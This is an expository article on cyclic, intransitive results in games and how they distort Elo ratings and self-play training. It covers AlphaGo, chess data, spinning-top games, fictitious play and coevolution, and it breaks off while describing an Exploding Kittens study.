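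Adding more copies of C makes this worse. As their number grows, games against C dominate every agent's total, so B's lead over C and C's lead over A each approach 382 points. B's lead over A therefore approaches 763 points, even though A beats B nine times out of ten.

Copies also distort the transitive trio. With ten copies of B, A's lead over C shrinks from 221 points to about 88, and A's predicted win rate against C falls from 78% to 62%. The true rate is 90%. (Lanctot and colleagues report 98 points and 63%.) As the copies multiply, the lead approaches 35 + 14 = 49 points, the same as if A and C had never played each other.

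If an agent changes slowly for part of a training run, checkpoints saved at regular intervals will include many near-copies, even if nobody adds them on purpose. Agents that beat the style these copies share gain rating points, and agents that lose to it lose them. Nash averaging, an alternative scoring method that Balduzzi and colleagues propose, is designed to ignore such duplicates.

### A cycle among Go programs

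The best-known example from trained agents involves AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo combined a policy network that suggests moves, a value network that estimates who is winning, and rollouts, which are quick simulated games. DeepMind ran a tournament between older Go programs and versions of AlphaGo with different combinations of these parts.

Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, found a cycle in the results. The version with only the value network beat the version with only the policy network, which beat Zen, a commercial program, which beat the value-network version. Put into the replicator equation, the three circle around a mixture. Balduzzi and colleagues then fitted Elo ratings to seven versions of AlphaGo and Zen together, and compared the predictions with the results:

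| Pairing | Actual win rate of the first | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Value network against policy network | 70% | 41% |
| Policy network against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against value network | 60% | 42% |

Elo predicts the wrong winner in two of the three pairings. Multidimensional Elo, which adds two more numbers per player, predicts all three winners correctly.

The least certain result in the circle is Zen's 60% win rate against the value-network version. Tuyls and colleagues report between 63 and 133 games for some other pairings in the tournament. If these two programs played a similar number, the margin of error would be about 8 to 12 percentage points, and the true win rate could be close to 50%.

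The cycle also had little bearing on how the versions of AlphaGo compared with each other, the question that mattered most to its developers. The full version, with all three parts, beat every other program, and Tuyls and colleagues found a cycle only when they added an outside opponent.

### The case for Elo

Elo's formula is wrong for most real games, but it may still predict their results better than the alternatives. Tang and colleagues tested this on eight large datasets, covering chess, Go, renju (a relative of five-in-a-row), tennis, Scrabble, StarCraft, matchups between decks in the card game Hearthstone, and Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two language models' answers.

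They first checked whether the results could have come from a Bradley-Terry model. For six of the collections, they fitted ratings to a random half of the games and tested whether those ratings improved predictions for the other half beyond a fresh fit to that half. The ratings did help, which they shouldn't under the model, so the model was wrong. On Hearthstone and Chatbot Arena this check found nothing, but a test for interactions between particular players rejected the model there too. These results don't prove that the games contain cycles, since a transitive table can also break Elo's formula.

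Each system then predicted every game from the games before it, and its score was the average of the same loss that Elo's update reduces. Lower is better, and always guessing 50% scores 0.693. The systems included a vector rating, which gives each player eight numbers and can represent cycles, and a simple record of each pair's past results.

| Results | Games per player | Elo | Vector rating | Record of each pair |
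|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Chess | 125 | 0.639 | 0.639 | not tested |
| Scrabble | 201 | 0.673 | 0.679 | 0.689 |
| Hearthstone decks | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |

A system with one rating per player did best in all six of the human games. In chess and Go that system was TrueSkill, a relative of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is, and plain Elo did very slightly worse than the vector rating. The vector rating did best on Hearthstone, and the systems were almost level on Chatbot Arena.

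Tang and colleagues explain the pattern by splitting the loss into two parts. The first is the error that would remain even with the best possible ratings, because the formula is wrong. The second, which they call regret, is the extra loss from learning the ratings from limited data. A system with more numbers to learn can have a smaller error from its formula but a larger regret. Elo has one number per player, while a system with a separate number for every pair among 185,000 chess players would have about 17 billion. Tang and colleagues prove that Elo's regret per game shrinks at least as fast as the square root of the ratio of players to games, even if players' strengths change and matchmaking depends on their ratings.

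If this explanation is right, the vector rating should predict better than Elo when players have met often enough. Tang and colleagues simulated games from a table of results between 888 agents from the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program. With millions of games, the vector rating predicted better than Elo. It also did better when they kept only the 480 most active players from the Go data, who had played each other far more often.

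Self-play populations are usually more like the AlphaStar agents than like online chess players, because a trainer has a few dozen checkpoints and can make them play as often as the computing budget allows. The badminton agents each played 6,000 rallies against their 30 opponents, more than the average Hearthstone deck in these data. With that many games, the reduction in regret is small and the error from the formula matters more.

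The prediction test also covers only the games that people played, mostly against opponents of similar strength. In the chess data, most games were between players whose ranks were within 20 percentage points of each other. Success on such games is useful for predicting more of them, but it is weak evidence about games between players far apart on the scale. On the neighbours-only schedule, Elo's ratings for the twelve checkpoints would achieve the lowest possible loss on the same test.

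## How much intransitivity is there in the games agents are trained on?

Most games that people play for fun seem to have both a ranking and cycles, with the most cycles among players of intermediate skill. How much intransitivity researchers find depends on which players they compare and how many games each pair has played. Go has cycles of astronomical length among all possible ways of playing it, but there may be none among a few checkpoints from one training run.

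### The spinning top hypothesis

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes a common shape for such games. If all the strategies are stacked from weakest at the bottom to strongest at the top, and the stack is wider where there is more cyclic competition among strategies of similar strength, the result should look like a toy top, wide in the middle and narrow at both ends.

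"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" starts from what makes a game worth playing. Practice must be rewarded, so experienced players must usually beat novices, which gives the game a ranking. The game also needs a variety of styles, such as openings in chess or Go that work well against some openings and badly against others. Players of similar strength can then beat each other in cycles. As players get stronger, they learn to cope with more styles, and skill decides more of the results. There is also little variety at the weakest level, because very few strategies lose to everyone. Rock-paper-scissors has no ranking, so the paper's hypothesis doesn't apply to it.

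If the hypothesis is right, an agent that starts from random play must pass through the widest part of the top, where beating its last opponent is the weakest evidence of overall strength. An agent that starts by imitating human experts, or that searches ahead before each move, starts higher up and may avoid much of this intransitivity.

### Why long cycles must exist

Czarnecki and colleagues prove that many games contain extremely long cycles. The idea is that two players can send each other messages through their moves before the result is settled. Suppose we want three Go strategies that beat each other like rock, paper and scissors:

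1. Number the strategies 1, 2 and 3, and build the table of wanted results into each of them.
2. Have each strategy use its early moves as a code for its own number.
3. Have each strategy work out its opponent's number from the opponent's moves.
4. Have both look up the result in the table. The one that is supposed to lose resigns.

This works for any table of wins and losses, as long as the players have enough moves to send their numbers. An n-bit message can distinguish 2^n strategies, so if each player can send n bits while either player can still win, the game contains 2^n strategies whose results against each other can be anything we choose.

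In Go, the players can each take 180 points on one half of the board, leave the middle point empty, and fill their halves in any order. There are 180! possible orders, so a player can signal more than 1,000 bits by choosing one. Go therefore contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, or about 10^301. Tic-tac-toe players can signal 5.58 bits, enough for a cycle of 47 strategies. Rock-paper-scissors players can signal none, because the first move settles the result. For a ten-minute match of StarCraft or Dota 2, the estimate is at least 36,000 bits if the players signal with 60 tiny movements a second.

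The length of the longest cycle is a poor guide to how badly a rating will mislead, because a long cycle doesn't need many upsets. In the table that gives the 47-strategy cycle, each strategy beats all those with lower numbers, except that strategy 1 beats strategy 47. This is one upset in 1,081 pairings, and a rating would predict nearly all the others correctly. The theorem also allows the opposite extreme, in which each strategy beats exactly 23 of the others and all 47 get the same Elo rating.

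The strategies in the proof are also very weak at Go. A player who spends the opening filling half the board in a prearranged order would lose to almost anyone trying to win. People don't play like this, and an agent rewarded for winning has little incentive to learn to. The theorem proves that the cycles exist, but not that an agent would encounter them in training. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that it also doesn't prove that games are shaped like spinning tops.

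"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" found a hint of the spinning-top shape in tic-tac-toe without having to choose a sample of players. It calculated how much room for signalling remains for strategies that search a fixed number of moves ahead. The room shrinks quickly as the search deepens, because a strategy that can see how to force a result has fewer free moves to use as a code. However, this calculation gives only a minimum length for the longest cycle, and the true length might not shrink as fast.

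### Sorting strategies into Nash clusters

To look for the shape in actual results, Czarnecki and colleagues introduced a method called Nash clustering, which sorts a table of results into layers:

1. Find the Nash equilibrium of the whole table. If there are several, take the one that spreads its probability most evenly.
2. Put every strategy that the equilibrium uses into the first cluster.
3. Remove those strategies and find the equilibrium of the rest. The strategies it uses form the second cluster.
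4. Repeat until no strategies are left.

A cluster's place in the order measures its strength, and its size measures how much cyclic competition there is at that level. Suppose a game has six strategies. A champion beats all the others, and a novice loses to all of them. Rock, paper and scissors beat each other in the usual cycle, and a sixth strategy beats rock but loses to paper and scissors. The champion is the first cluster. Without the champion, the equilibrium is an equal mixture of rock, paper and scissors, because the sixth strategy loses to that mixture on average. These three form the second cluster. The sixth strategy is the third cluster and the novice is the fourth, so the cluster sizes are 1, 3, 1 and 1.

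In a fully transitive table, every cluster has one member. In general, each cluster at least breaks even against every later one when both sides choose their best mixture of members. An individual member can still lose to a strategy in a later cluster, as rock does here.

### Nine games played by programs

Even tic-tac-toe has more than 10^567 strategies, so the researchers sampled them. They used eight small board games: tic-tac-toe, a version in which completing a line loses, Connect Four, 3×3 Hex, and Go and Quoridor on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. For each game they set up 2,000 players. Most searched up to nine moves ahead, some trying to win and others to lose. The rest chose their moves by simulating 10, 100 or 1,000 games. Each type came in 50 versions with different random seeds. Every pair played twice, taking turns to go first. Removing duplicates left about 1,000 players per game. The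 ninth game was StarCraft II, for which they used the results of 900 agents from AlphaStar's training league.

In all nine games, the clusters were largest at medium strength and smaller towards both ends. In some games, such as 3×3 Go, even the strongest clusters contained several strategies.

Some games that researchers use to study game theory look different. In Blotto, two players each spread ten units over five fields, and the one with more units on a field wins it. The clusters keep growing towards the top, because a predictable division of the units is easy to beat, so the best players have to choose at random among many divisions. Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards, shows a similar pattern. Clusters may therefore shrink less towards the top, or not at all, in games where strong players have to bluff or hide their plans.

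In the eight board games, the seeds fix every player's moves, so two games settle each pairing exactly. The choice of players is a bigger concern than chance. The size of a cluster depends partly on how many different players of that strength are in the sample, and using 50 seeds for every search depth can produce many different mediocre players. The result fits the idea that there are more ways to be mediocre than to be excellent, but a different way of generating players could give a spinning top with different proportions.

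Czarnecki and colleagues warn that the StarCraft results reflect AlphaStar's population more than the game. None of those agents tried to lose, but there is still little intransitivity among the weakest. This is because later agents trained to beat the earliest agents, which never trained to defend against them. Cycles began to appear when "exploiters", agents trained to find weaknesses in others, joined the league.

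### A billion games of human chess

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in human play. They collected more than a billion games from Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server. They sampled 120,000 games a month from Lichess, which made up most of the data, so that every month counted equally.

Most pairs of players never play each other, so a table with a row for each player would be nearly empty. Sanjaya and colleagues instead grouped players into rating bands and treated each band as one strategy. Each entry in the table is the average score of one band against another, with both colours counted equally. They then measured the sizes of the Nash clusters and counted the three-band cycles that included each band. Both measures peaked at ratings between 1300 and 1700 in every year from 2013 to 2020.

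This looks like strong support for the spinning top, but there are three problems with the measurement.

A rating band averages over many people, so most of the differences in style that could produce cycles cancel out.

Second, bands with similar ratings should score close to 50% against each other, so chance can decide which one comes out ahead. If two bands are ten points apart, Elo's formula predicts that the stronger one will score 51.4%. It takes nearly 5,000 games to distinguish that reliably from an even score. If three players are exactly equal, each of their three pairings is a coin toss. Two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so the players will appear to beat each other in a circle one time in four, however many games they play.

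Third, when a pairing had no games, Sanjaya and colleagues filled the gap with Elo's prediction, which can't produce a cycle. Gaps are probably most common at the ends of the scale, where there are few players, so the method could make play at the top and bottom look more transitive than it is.

Sanjaya and colleagues also suggest that cycles could explain why many people get stuck at ratings between 1300 and 1700, because they have to learn to beat many styles before they can move up. But most players are in this range anyway, so the fact that cycles also peak there is weak evidence that they hold people back.

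Czarnecki and colleagues show that noise alone can make a game look more intransitive than it is. They gave 1,000 imaginary players Elo ratings and used them to calculate a perfectly transitive table of results. When they added random errors to the table, the Nash clusters grew significantly, although the players' underlying strengths had not changed.

### Three checkpoints of a Xiangqi program

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *JiangJun*, applied the band method to more than 10,000 human games of Xiangqi (Chinese chess) from an online gaming site. They also found the largest clusters in the middle. With so few games, chance matters even more. With 50 bands, for example, each pairing would have about eight games on average.

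They also report a cycle among three checkpoints of a program that learned Xiangqi by self-play using DeepMind's AlphaZero method. The first beat the second 62% of the time, the second beat the third 54% of the time, and the third beat the first 63% of the time. Each pair played at least 100 games.

The 54% result is the weakest evidence for a cycle. If the second and third checkpoints were evenly matched and there were no draws, the second would win at least 54 of 100 games about 24% of the time. If the third is actually slightly better, there is no cycle, and the order from strongest to weakest is third, first, second.

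The evidence against Elo's formula is stronger than the evidence for a cycle. The rating leads implied by the three results add up to about 205 points around the cycle. Under Elo's formula, they should add up to zero, and with 100 games per pair, chance would typically move the total by only about 60 points. Given the other two results, the formula predicts that the second checkpoint would beat the third only about 27% of the time. These calculations assume the checkpoints were not chosen for their results. If Li and colleagues searched many checkpoints to find these three, both the cycle and the large total are weaker evidence.

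### Transitive games that Elo doesn't fit

Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, whose title says that real-world games are "transitive, not additive", used a method that separates the two questions. "Additive" means that the rating leads add up as Elo's formula requires. The method gives each player two numbers, a strength s and a consistency v, and when the main pattern in the results is a ranking, it sets the log-odds that A beats B at

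v_A × v_B × (s_A − s_B).

The stronger player is always the favourite, so these predictions are transitive. A very consistent player reliably beats weaker players and loses to stronger ones, while an inconsistent player's results are all closer to even. If everyone has a consistency of one, the predictions are the same as Elo's.

In the earlier example, where the first player beats both others 55% of the time but the second beats the third 90% of the time, Elo wrongly puts the second player at the top. Strengths of 2, 1 and 0 with consistencies of 0.096, 2.10 and 1.05 reproduce all three results exactly and put the first player at the top. This fit isn't evidence for the method, because the method has enough parameters to fit any three players.

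Bertrand and colleagues tested the method on 4.7 million Lichess games between strong players, at least one of them rated 2400 or more and both at least 2200. They also used 1.7 million games from StarCraft II tournaments. The results depended on how often the players in each pair had met:

| Game | Pairs included | Main pattern in the results |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | More than 60 or 70 games together | Strongly transitive |
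| Chess | More than 80 games together | Fully transitive |
| StarCraft II | More than 200 games together | Mostly transitive, but less so than chess |

This suggests that some of the apparent cycles in smaller samples are noise. But a stricter cut-off also changes who is in the sample, because people who have played each other 80 times are probably of similar strength.

"Transitive" here describes the largest pattern the method finds in a table, and the table can contain smaller cyclic patterns too. The chess players were also all strong, and the spinning top hypothesis predicts few cycles among strong players. The finding therefore fits the hypothesis, but doesn't show how many cycles there are among players of intermediate skill.

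Bertrand and colleagues also tested how well their method predicts unseen results by hiding a fifth of the entries in the tables from Czarnecki and colleagues' study and in some artificial games. Their method predicted the hidden entries better than Elo on average, with the largest gains in cyclic games such as Blotto and Kuhn poker. On the human StarCraft results, the gain was small and appeared only when they kept the consistencies close to one. As in the tests by Tang and colleagues, Elo's formula can be wrong without making its predictions much worse.

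### Why similar agents tend to form a ranking

The players in these studies differ a lot, while successive checkpoints in self-play are often similar. *Similarity Suppresses Cyclicity* (Cebra and Strang, 2022) shows that cycles are less likely among similar players. It describes each player by a list of traits, which for an agent could be its weights, and assumes that results depend smoothly on those traits, so a small change in a player changes its results only slightly.

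When players have similar traits, one player's advantage over another has two parts. One is the difference between their ratings. The other depends on how their traits interact, and can produce a cycle. Halving the distances between the players halves the rating part but cuts the interaction part to a quarter, so when the players are similar enough, the rating part decides nearly all the results.

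For example, suppose each player has two traits, and the advantage of player x over player y is

(x₁ − y₁) + (x₁y₂ − x₂y₁).

The first bracket is the rating part, and the second is the interaction part. Suppose three players are spaced evenly around a circle centred on the point where both traits are zero. They always beat each other in a cycle if the radius is more than 2, and always form a ranking if it is less than 1.

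This argument fails at a balance point, where the rating part has no slope and no small change would give an agent an edge over its own copy. Both parts then shrink at the same rate as the players become more alike, so cycles can survive however similar the players are. In *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors*, Cebra and Strang (2024) simulated populations that copied their most successful members with small random changes. In one set of artificial games, competition was completely cyclic at the start but only 6% cyclic by the end. In a version of the game of chicken, which has such a balance point, about 10% remained cyclic. That share stayed at about 40% when the random changes were ten times larger, because they kept the population diverse.

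The amount of intransitivity found in Go depends on which players are compared. In their 2022 paper, Cebra and Strang cite earlier work that found many cycles among agents trained to be diverse, but found that DeepMind's agents formed a ranking. Their 2024 paper notes that researchers have trained Go programs that beat superhuman ones but lose to human amateurs. The superhuman programs beat those amateurs, so the cycle includes some of the strongest players in the world. A tournament between checkpoints of a single superhuman program would miss this cycle because it wouldn't include the weak program.

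While an agent is still learning, neighbouring checkpoints are similar and the agent can still improve against a copy of itself. Both conditions make a consistent ranking more likely, so we should expect new checkpoints to beat their recent predecessors. But the same would happen if training were moving slowly around a large cycle, because a short stretch of the cycle would also look like steady improvement.

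When training levels off, the agent may be near an equilibrium, and neighbouring checkpoints could then form real cycles. Their results against each other would also be close to even, so chance would produce false cycles. Results may not change smoothly between checkpoints either, since a tiny change in a network's weights can change a decisive move. A trainer who wants to find cycles should therefore match checkpoints from far apart in the run and play enough games to trust the close results. Distinguishing a 54% win rate from an even one takes about 600 games.

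## Does training by self-play go round in circles?

Self-play can go round in circles even when every new agent beats the one before it. This depends on the game and on whether the agent trains against its latest copy or its whole history. Cycles and real progress occurred together in the one experiment described below that measured both.

### The disc game

Balduzzi and colleagues show the problem with a game in which each agent is a point in a flat disc. An agent v at position (v₁, v₂) scores

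v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

against an agent w, and a positive score is a win for v. The score equals the product of the two agents' distances from the centre, times the sine of the anticlockwise angle from v to w. Each agent therefore beats everyone up to half a turn ahead of it (anticlockwise) and loses to everyone up to half a turn behind. Three agents at equal distances round the rim play rock-paper-scissors with each other, and the agent at the centre ties with everyone.

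Suppose the disc has radius 1 and self-play starts with an agent at (1, 0). An agent v scores −v₂ against a frozen copy at that point. Lowering v₂ raises the score fastest, so a training step of 0.1 moves the agent to (1, −0.1), where it beats its old self by 0.1. Each step is at right angles to the line from the centre to the agent, so it turns the agent clockwise by 5.7 degrees. It also takes the agent slightly outside the disc, so we pull it back to the rim.

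| Step | Total turn | Score against the previous agent | Score against the starting agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6° | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 16 | 91° | +0.10 | +1.00 |
| 31 | 177° | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| 32 | 183° | +0.10 | −0.05 |
| 47 | 268° | +0.10 | −1.00 |
| 63 | 360° | +0.10 | 0.00 |

For the first 16 steps, the agent improves against its starting version. From step 32 it loses to that version, and after 63 steps it is back where it began. Smaller steps only slow the cycle. With steps of 0.01, the agent first loses to its starting version at step 315.

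If we read the scores as log-odds, each agent beats its predecessor 52.5% of the time. Elo ratings fitted only to matches between neighbours would rise by 17 points a step, or about 1,090 points a lap, even though the agents had not improved.

If the score is instead v₁ − w₁, the game is transitive, because an agent's first coordinate is its rating. The opponent's term is a constant, so the direction of improvement is the same against everyone. If an agent starts at the left edge of the disc and moves in steps of 0.1, each step adds 0.1 to its lead over every earlier version. After 20 steps it reaches the rightmost point, which beats every other agent.

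The two-trait game in the previous section adds these two scores together. The sum can be rewritten as x₁(y₂ + 1) − (x₂ + 1)y₁, which is the disc game with its centre moved to (0, −1). If the disc of possible agents has a radius below 1, the new centre lies outside it. The agents then span an angle of less than half a turn around that centre, so they form a ranking, and self-play climbs to the top and stops. If the radius is above 1, the centre lies inside the disc and self-play circles it for ever. Both cases use the same training rule and scoring formula, and differ only in the variety of possible agents.

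### Training against the average of past opponents

George Brown proposed a different rule, called fictitious play, in 1951. Each player plays the best response to the average of all the opponent's past moves. In self-play, this means training each new agent against all the earlier ones, weighted equally, instead of only the latest.

In the disc game, an agent's average score against a group equals its score against the group's average position. So the best response to the group is the point on the rim a quarter turn clockwise from that average. Each agent's position can be drawn as an arrow from the centre. Each new arrow has length 1 and is at right angles to the sum of the earlier ones, so by Pythagoras's theorem it adds exactly 1 to the squared length of the sum. After t agents the sum has length √t, and the average position is 1/√t from the centre.

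The centre is the unbeatable agent, so the collection as a whole keeps getting harder to exploit. An opponent trained to beat a random pick from the collection can win 0.1 points per game after 100 agents, but only 0.01 after 10,000. The latest agent is still circling the rim, though each lap takes longer than the last, and the right opponent still beats it by a full point.

The same thing happens in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose two players both start with rock and switch only when another throw would have scored strictly higher against all the throws so far. They play 1 rock, 3 papers, 6 scissors, 9 rocks, 12 papers and 15 scissors, with each later run three throws longer than the one before. After these 46 rounds, the best reply to the whole record is rock, which would have scored a net 6 points, or 0.13 per round, while the best reply to the current throw still wins every time.

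Always replying to the latest throw also gives equal thirds on average, but this matches the equilibrium only because the stakes are equal. If the stake doubles when rock meets scissors, the average is still equal thirds, although paper's share should be one half. An opponent who always plays rock wins an average of a third of a point per round against that equal mix. The average of fictitious play converges to the correct equilibrium.

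Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages approach equilibrium in every zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies, but her proof allowed for very slow progress. The gap from equilibrium is the total that the two players could gain by switching to best responses against each other's averages. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that this gap always shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t, as it does in the examples above. At that rate, halving the gap takes four times as many rounds.

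The conjecture is false. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) constructs a game with ten strategies per player in which halving the gap takes eight times as many rounds. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) proves that for every whole number k ≥ 2 there is a game in which the gap after t rounds shrinks like t^(−1/k), so halving it takes 2^k times as many rounds. The game for k = 8 has 76 strategies, and halving the gap takes 256 times as many rounds. The construction starts from rock-paper-scissors and repeatedly adds strategies that make play follow long stretches of the smaller game's path, then reset and follow it again.

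These are carefully designed payoff matrices, and a population of trained agents may behave much better. Still, a trainer can't assume that the average of a few dozen checkpoints is close to equilibrium just because, in theory, it will eventually get there.

The average may not settle on a single mixture either. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, studies games with a whole range of equilibrium mixtures. In one of them, a player with two strategies is at equilibrium whenever it plays the first between 25% and 75% of the time. If that player starts with no record of past play, its average ends up in this range but never stops moving within it. This doesn't harm the player, because every mixture in the range is equally safe.

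### Learners that change gradually

Fictitious play jumps from one pure strategy to another, but most learning algorithms shift a little at a time. A large family of them works like this:

1. Keep a running total of what each strategy would have earned against everything the opponent has played.
2. Choose the mixture with the highest total, minus a penalty for being lopsided.

Without the penalty, this is fictitious play. One choice of penalty gives a form of gradient ascent. Another gives multiplicative weights, which multiplies each strategy's share by e^(η × payoff), where η is the step size, and then rescales the shares to add up to 1. As the step size approaches zero, multiplicative weights becomes the replicator equation.

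Theorists usually judge such learners by regret, which is how much more the best single strategy in hindsight would have earned than the learner did. In self-play, the learner's expected payoff against its own copy is zero in every round, so its regret per round is what the best fixed opponent would have won, on average, against its past mixtures. If regret per round falls towards zero, the average mixture becomes impossible to exploit.

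This guarantee doesn't cover the current mixture. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, studied two such learners in zero-sum games with infinitely small steps. If the game has an equilibrium that uses every strategy, almost every path keeps returning close to its starting point, as it does under the replicator equation. The proof follows a cloud of possible starting points, using the differences between the running totals as coordinates. The cloud changes shape but keeps its volume, so it can't shrink to a point. Because it also stays within a bounded region, almost every path in it must return close to its start. The result holds for any penalty in the family, even if the two players use different ones.

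With steps of a fixed size, the current mixture spirals outwards instead of circling. In rock-paper-scissors, each step of multiplicative weights shrinks the product of the three shares, which moves the mixture further from equal shares. A population that changes in discrete steps does the same.

Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, prove that multiplicative weights with a fixed step size is chaotic in zero-sum games, meaning tiny differences in the running totals grow until day-to-day play is unpredictable. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) adds that in almost all zero-sum games, the players do not stay reasonably close to the equilibrium.

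The average mixture can still approach equilibrium. Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, study the case closest to self-play, in which both players start from the same mixture and use the same algorithm. Their games arrange any number of strategies in a ring, where each one beats one neighbour and loses to the other. They prove that, from almost every starting point, gradient descent with a large fixed step has a regret per round that falls like 1/√T over T rounds, even though the current mixture keeps cycling. As the step size grows, the algorithm becomes more like fictitious play, and the proof relies on both algorithms moving round the ring in the same way.

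All these guarantees therefore apply to playing a randomly chosen agent from the training history, but in a cyclic game they don't cover playing only the final agent.

### Predators, prey and the Red Queen

Researchers met the same problem in the 1990s, when they tried to evolve robots and programs by making them compete. In coevolution, two populations evolve together and each supplies the other's opponents. The researchers hoped for an arms race, in which better predators would force the evolution of better prey, and vice versa. They also knew that an arms race would be hard to detect, because one population's progress can cancel out the other's. This is called the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

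In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed testing the best individual of each generation against the best opponents from all earlier generations. Nolfi and Floreano's *Co-evolving predator and prey robots* (1998) added opponents from later generations and called the test the Master Tournament.

Their robots competed in a walled arena 47 centimetres square. The predator had a simple camera, and the prey could drive twice as fast. The predator won by touching the prey within 500 moves. Each robot had a small neural network whose weights evolved. Two populations of 100 evolved for 100 generations in simulation, and each individual played the best opponents from ten earlier generations. After each generation, the best 20 in each population each produced five randomly mutated offspring.

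In ten runs of this experiment, average performance in the Master Tournament did not rise. Individual runs had periods of improvement followed by sudden drops. In a true arms race, predators would catch all the prey of earlier generations, and prey would escape all the earlier predators. Even in the best run, wins and losses were scattered almost evenly, whichever side came from the later generation.

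Nolfi and Floreano explain this with a cycle of four steps. Suppose predators use strategy A1, which works against prey strategy B1:

1. The prey switch to B2, which beats A1.
2. The predators switch to A2, which beats B2.
3. The prey return to B1, which beats A2.
4. The predators return to A1.

Each switch between strategies needs only a few mutations, and the robots do not have to improve. In every run, the robots lost and rediscovered the same kinds of strategy. They did this even though they faced opponents from ten different generations, so including some past opponents does not always prevent cycling.

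They then tried a "Hall of Fame", which keeps every past champion as a possible opponent. This made cycling less likely in the simple experiment. In a later experiment, ordinary coevolution tended to do better than the Hall of Fame. They suggest that an individual may sometimes do better with a simple strategy that is easy to change than with a complicated one that copes with everything.

One difficulty is deciding what the robots should be better at. *Coevolutionary intransitivity in games* (Richter, 2018) separates subjective fitness, based on results against current opponents, from objective fitness, which measures quality in general. Real games rarely have a known objective fitness, so researchers invent number games that do, such as the one Richard Watson and Jordan Pollack studied in 2001. In Richter's version, each player has a hidden strength, and its subjective fitness is the share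 of a random sample of opponents with a lower strength. A population with strengths from 1 to 10 then gets the same subjective scores as one with strengths from 101 to 110.

Thomas Miconi later distinguished three kinds of progress. Local progress means doing better against current opponents, historical progress means doing better against past ones too, and global progress means doing better against new ones too. In the disc game, the agent makes local progress at every step, but it beats all its ancestors for only 31 steps, and its average score against the whole disc is always zero. A Hall of Fame rewards historical progress directly, but measuring global progress requires opponents from outside the training run.

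### Digital Red Queen

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) measured both cycles and global progress in the same experiment. They used Core War, a 1984 programming game in which small programs called warriors fight inside a simulated computer to be the last one running. The warriors start at random places in a circular memory of 8,000 cells and take turns running one instruction each. Instructions and data share the same memory, so a warrior can crash another by overwriting its code.

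Training begins with a warrior written by a person. In each round, a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, repeatedly edits warriors to try to improve them. An archive keeps the best warrior of each type, defined by how much memory it uses and how many processes it starts. The warrior that does best in a battle against K previous champions becomes the next champion. K ranged from 1, which is close to plain self-play, to 10, the whole history.

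Kumar and colleagues started 96 runs from different human warriors and looked for cycles of three among the champions of each run, using one-on-one battles averaged over 20 random placements. There were 77% fewer cycles with K = 10 than with K = 1. They note that this agrees with earlier work, including DeepMind's comparison of training schemes for AlphaStar.

They also tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors that were not used in training, and measured the share that each champion beat or tied. This share rose over the rounds at every setting of K, even K = 1, where the programs trained only against the latest champion and cycled much more.

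The gain matters because a warrior evolved against a single fixed opponent tends to do poorly against others. In a separate experiment, Kumar and colleagues evolved one specialist against each of 294 human warriors. Together, the specialists could beat or tie 96% of the human warriors, but each one beat or tied only 28% on average. A single champion from the multi-round runs beat or tied 85%.

Champions from different runs also had increasingly similar results against the human warriors, though their code stayed as varied as before. We would expect this if Core War has some general skill that every run gradually develops. The trend was weak, however, and appeared only in the combined results of many runs.

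A small change to the disc game shows that self-play can cycle and make progress at the same time. Give each agent a height as well as a position, and add 0.2 times the difference in height to the score. A training step of 0.1 now turns the agent by 5.7 degrees and raises it by 0.02, which is worth 0.004 points against everyone. After 47 steps the agent loses to its starting version by about 0.8 points. After 250 steps its added height is worth a full point, the most that turning can take away, so from then on it always beats its starting version. Agents at similar heights can still form cycles, but when the heights differ enough, the higher agent always wins.

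Kumar and colleagues count any higher score as a win, so some of their cycles are probably chance results between evenly matched warriors. If chance produces about the same number of false cycles at both settings, the real reduction is larger than 77%.

Even at K = 1, each round's archive started with all the previous champions, so the language model could go back to an old warrior and improve it. An agent in ordinary self-play can build only on its current weights. The rise in strength at K = 1 shows that training against a single recent opponent can produce lasting progress, but some of that progress may have come from keeping the old champions as starting points.

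## Have Elo ratings misled people about real training runs?

In the training runs that researchers have examined closely, agents with rising Elo ratings were usually getting better. The ratings were less reliable for judging how much the agents had improved and which opponents could still beat them.

### Fifty agents for a card game

In *ALPHA-KITTEN*, Ananda Kumar (2026) trained agents to play a two-player version of Exploding Kittens. The players draw from a deck that contains one Exploding Kitten, and whoever draws it without a Defuse card loses. Neither player sees the other's hand, and luck decides many games.

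Ananda Kumar made ten training runs of 1.25 million games each, using five recipes with two learning algorithms apiece. In most recipes, the agent first learned to copy some teachers and then played in a league of fixed opponents and frozen copies of itself. Three recipes matter most here:

- The mixed recipe used six teachers: five agents trained by different algorithms and a rule-based bot.
- The fixed-opponent recipe was the same, except that 40% of the time the league could choose only fixed opponents, not copies of the agent.
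- The single-algorithm recipe used six checkpoints from one algorithm as teachers.

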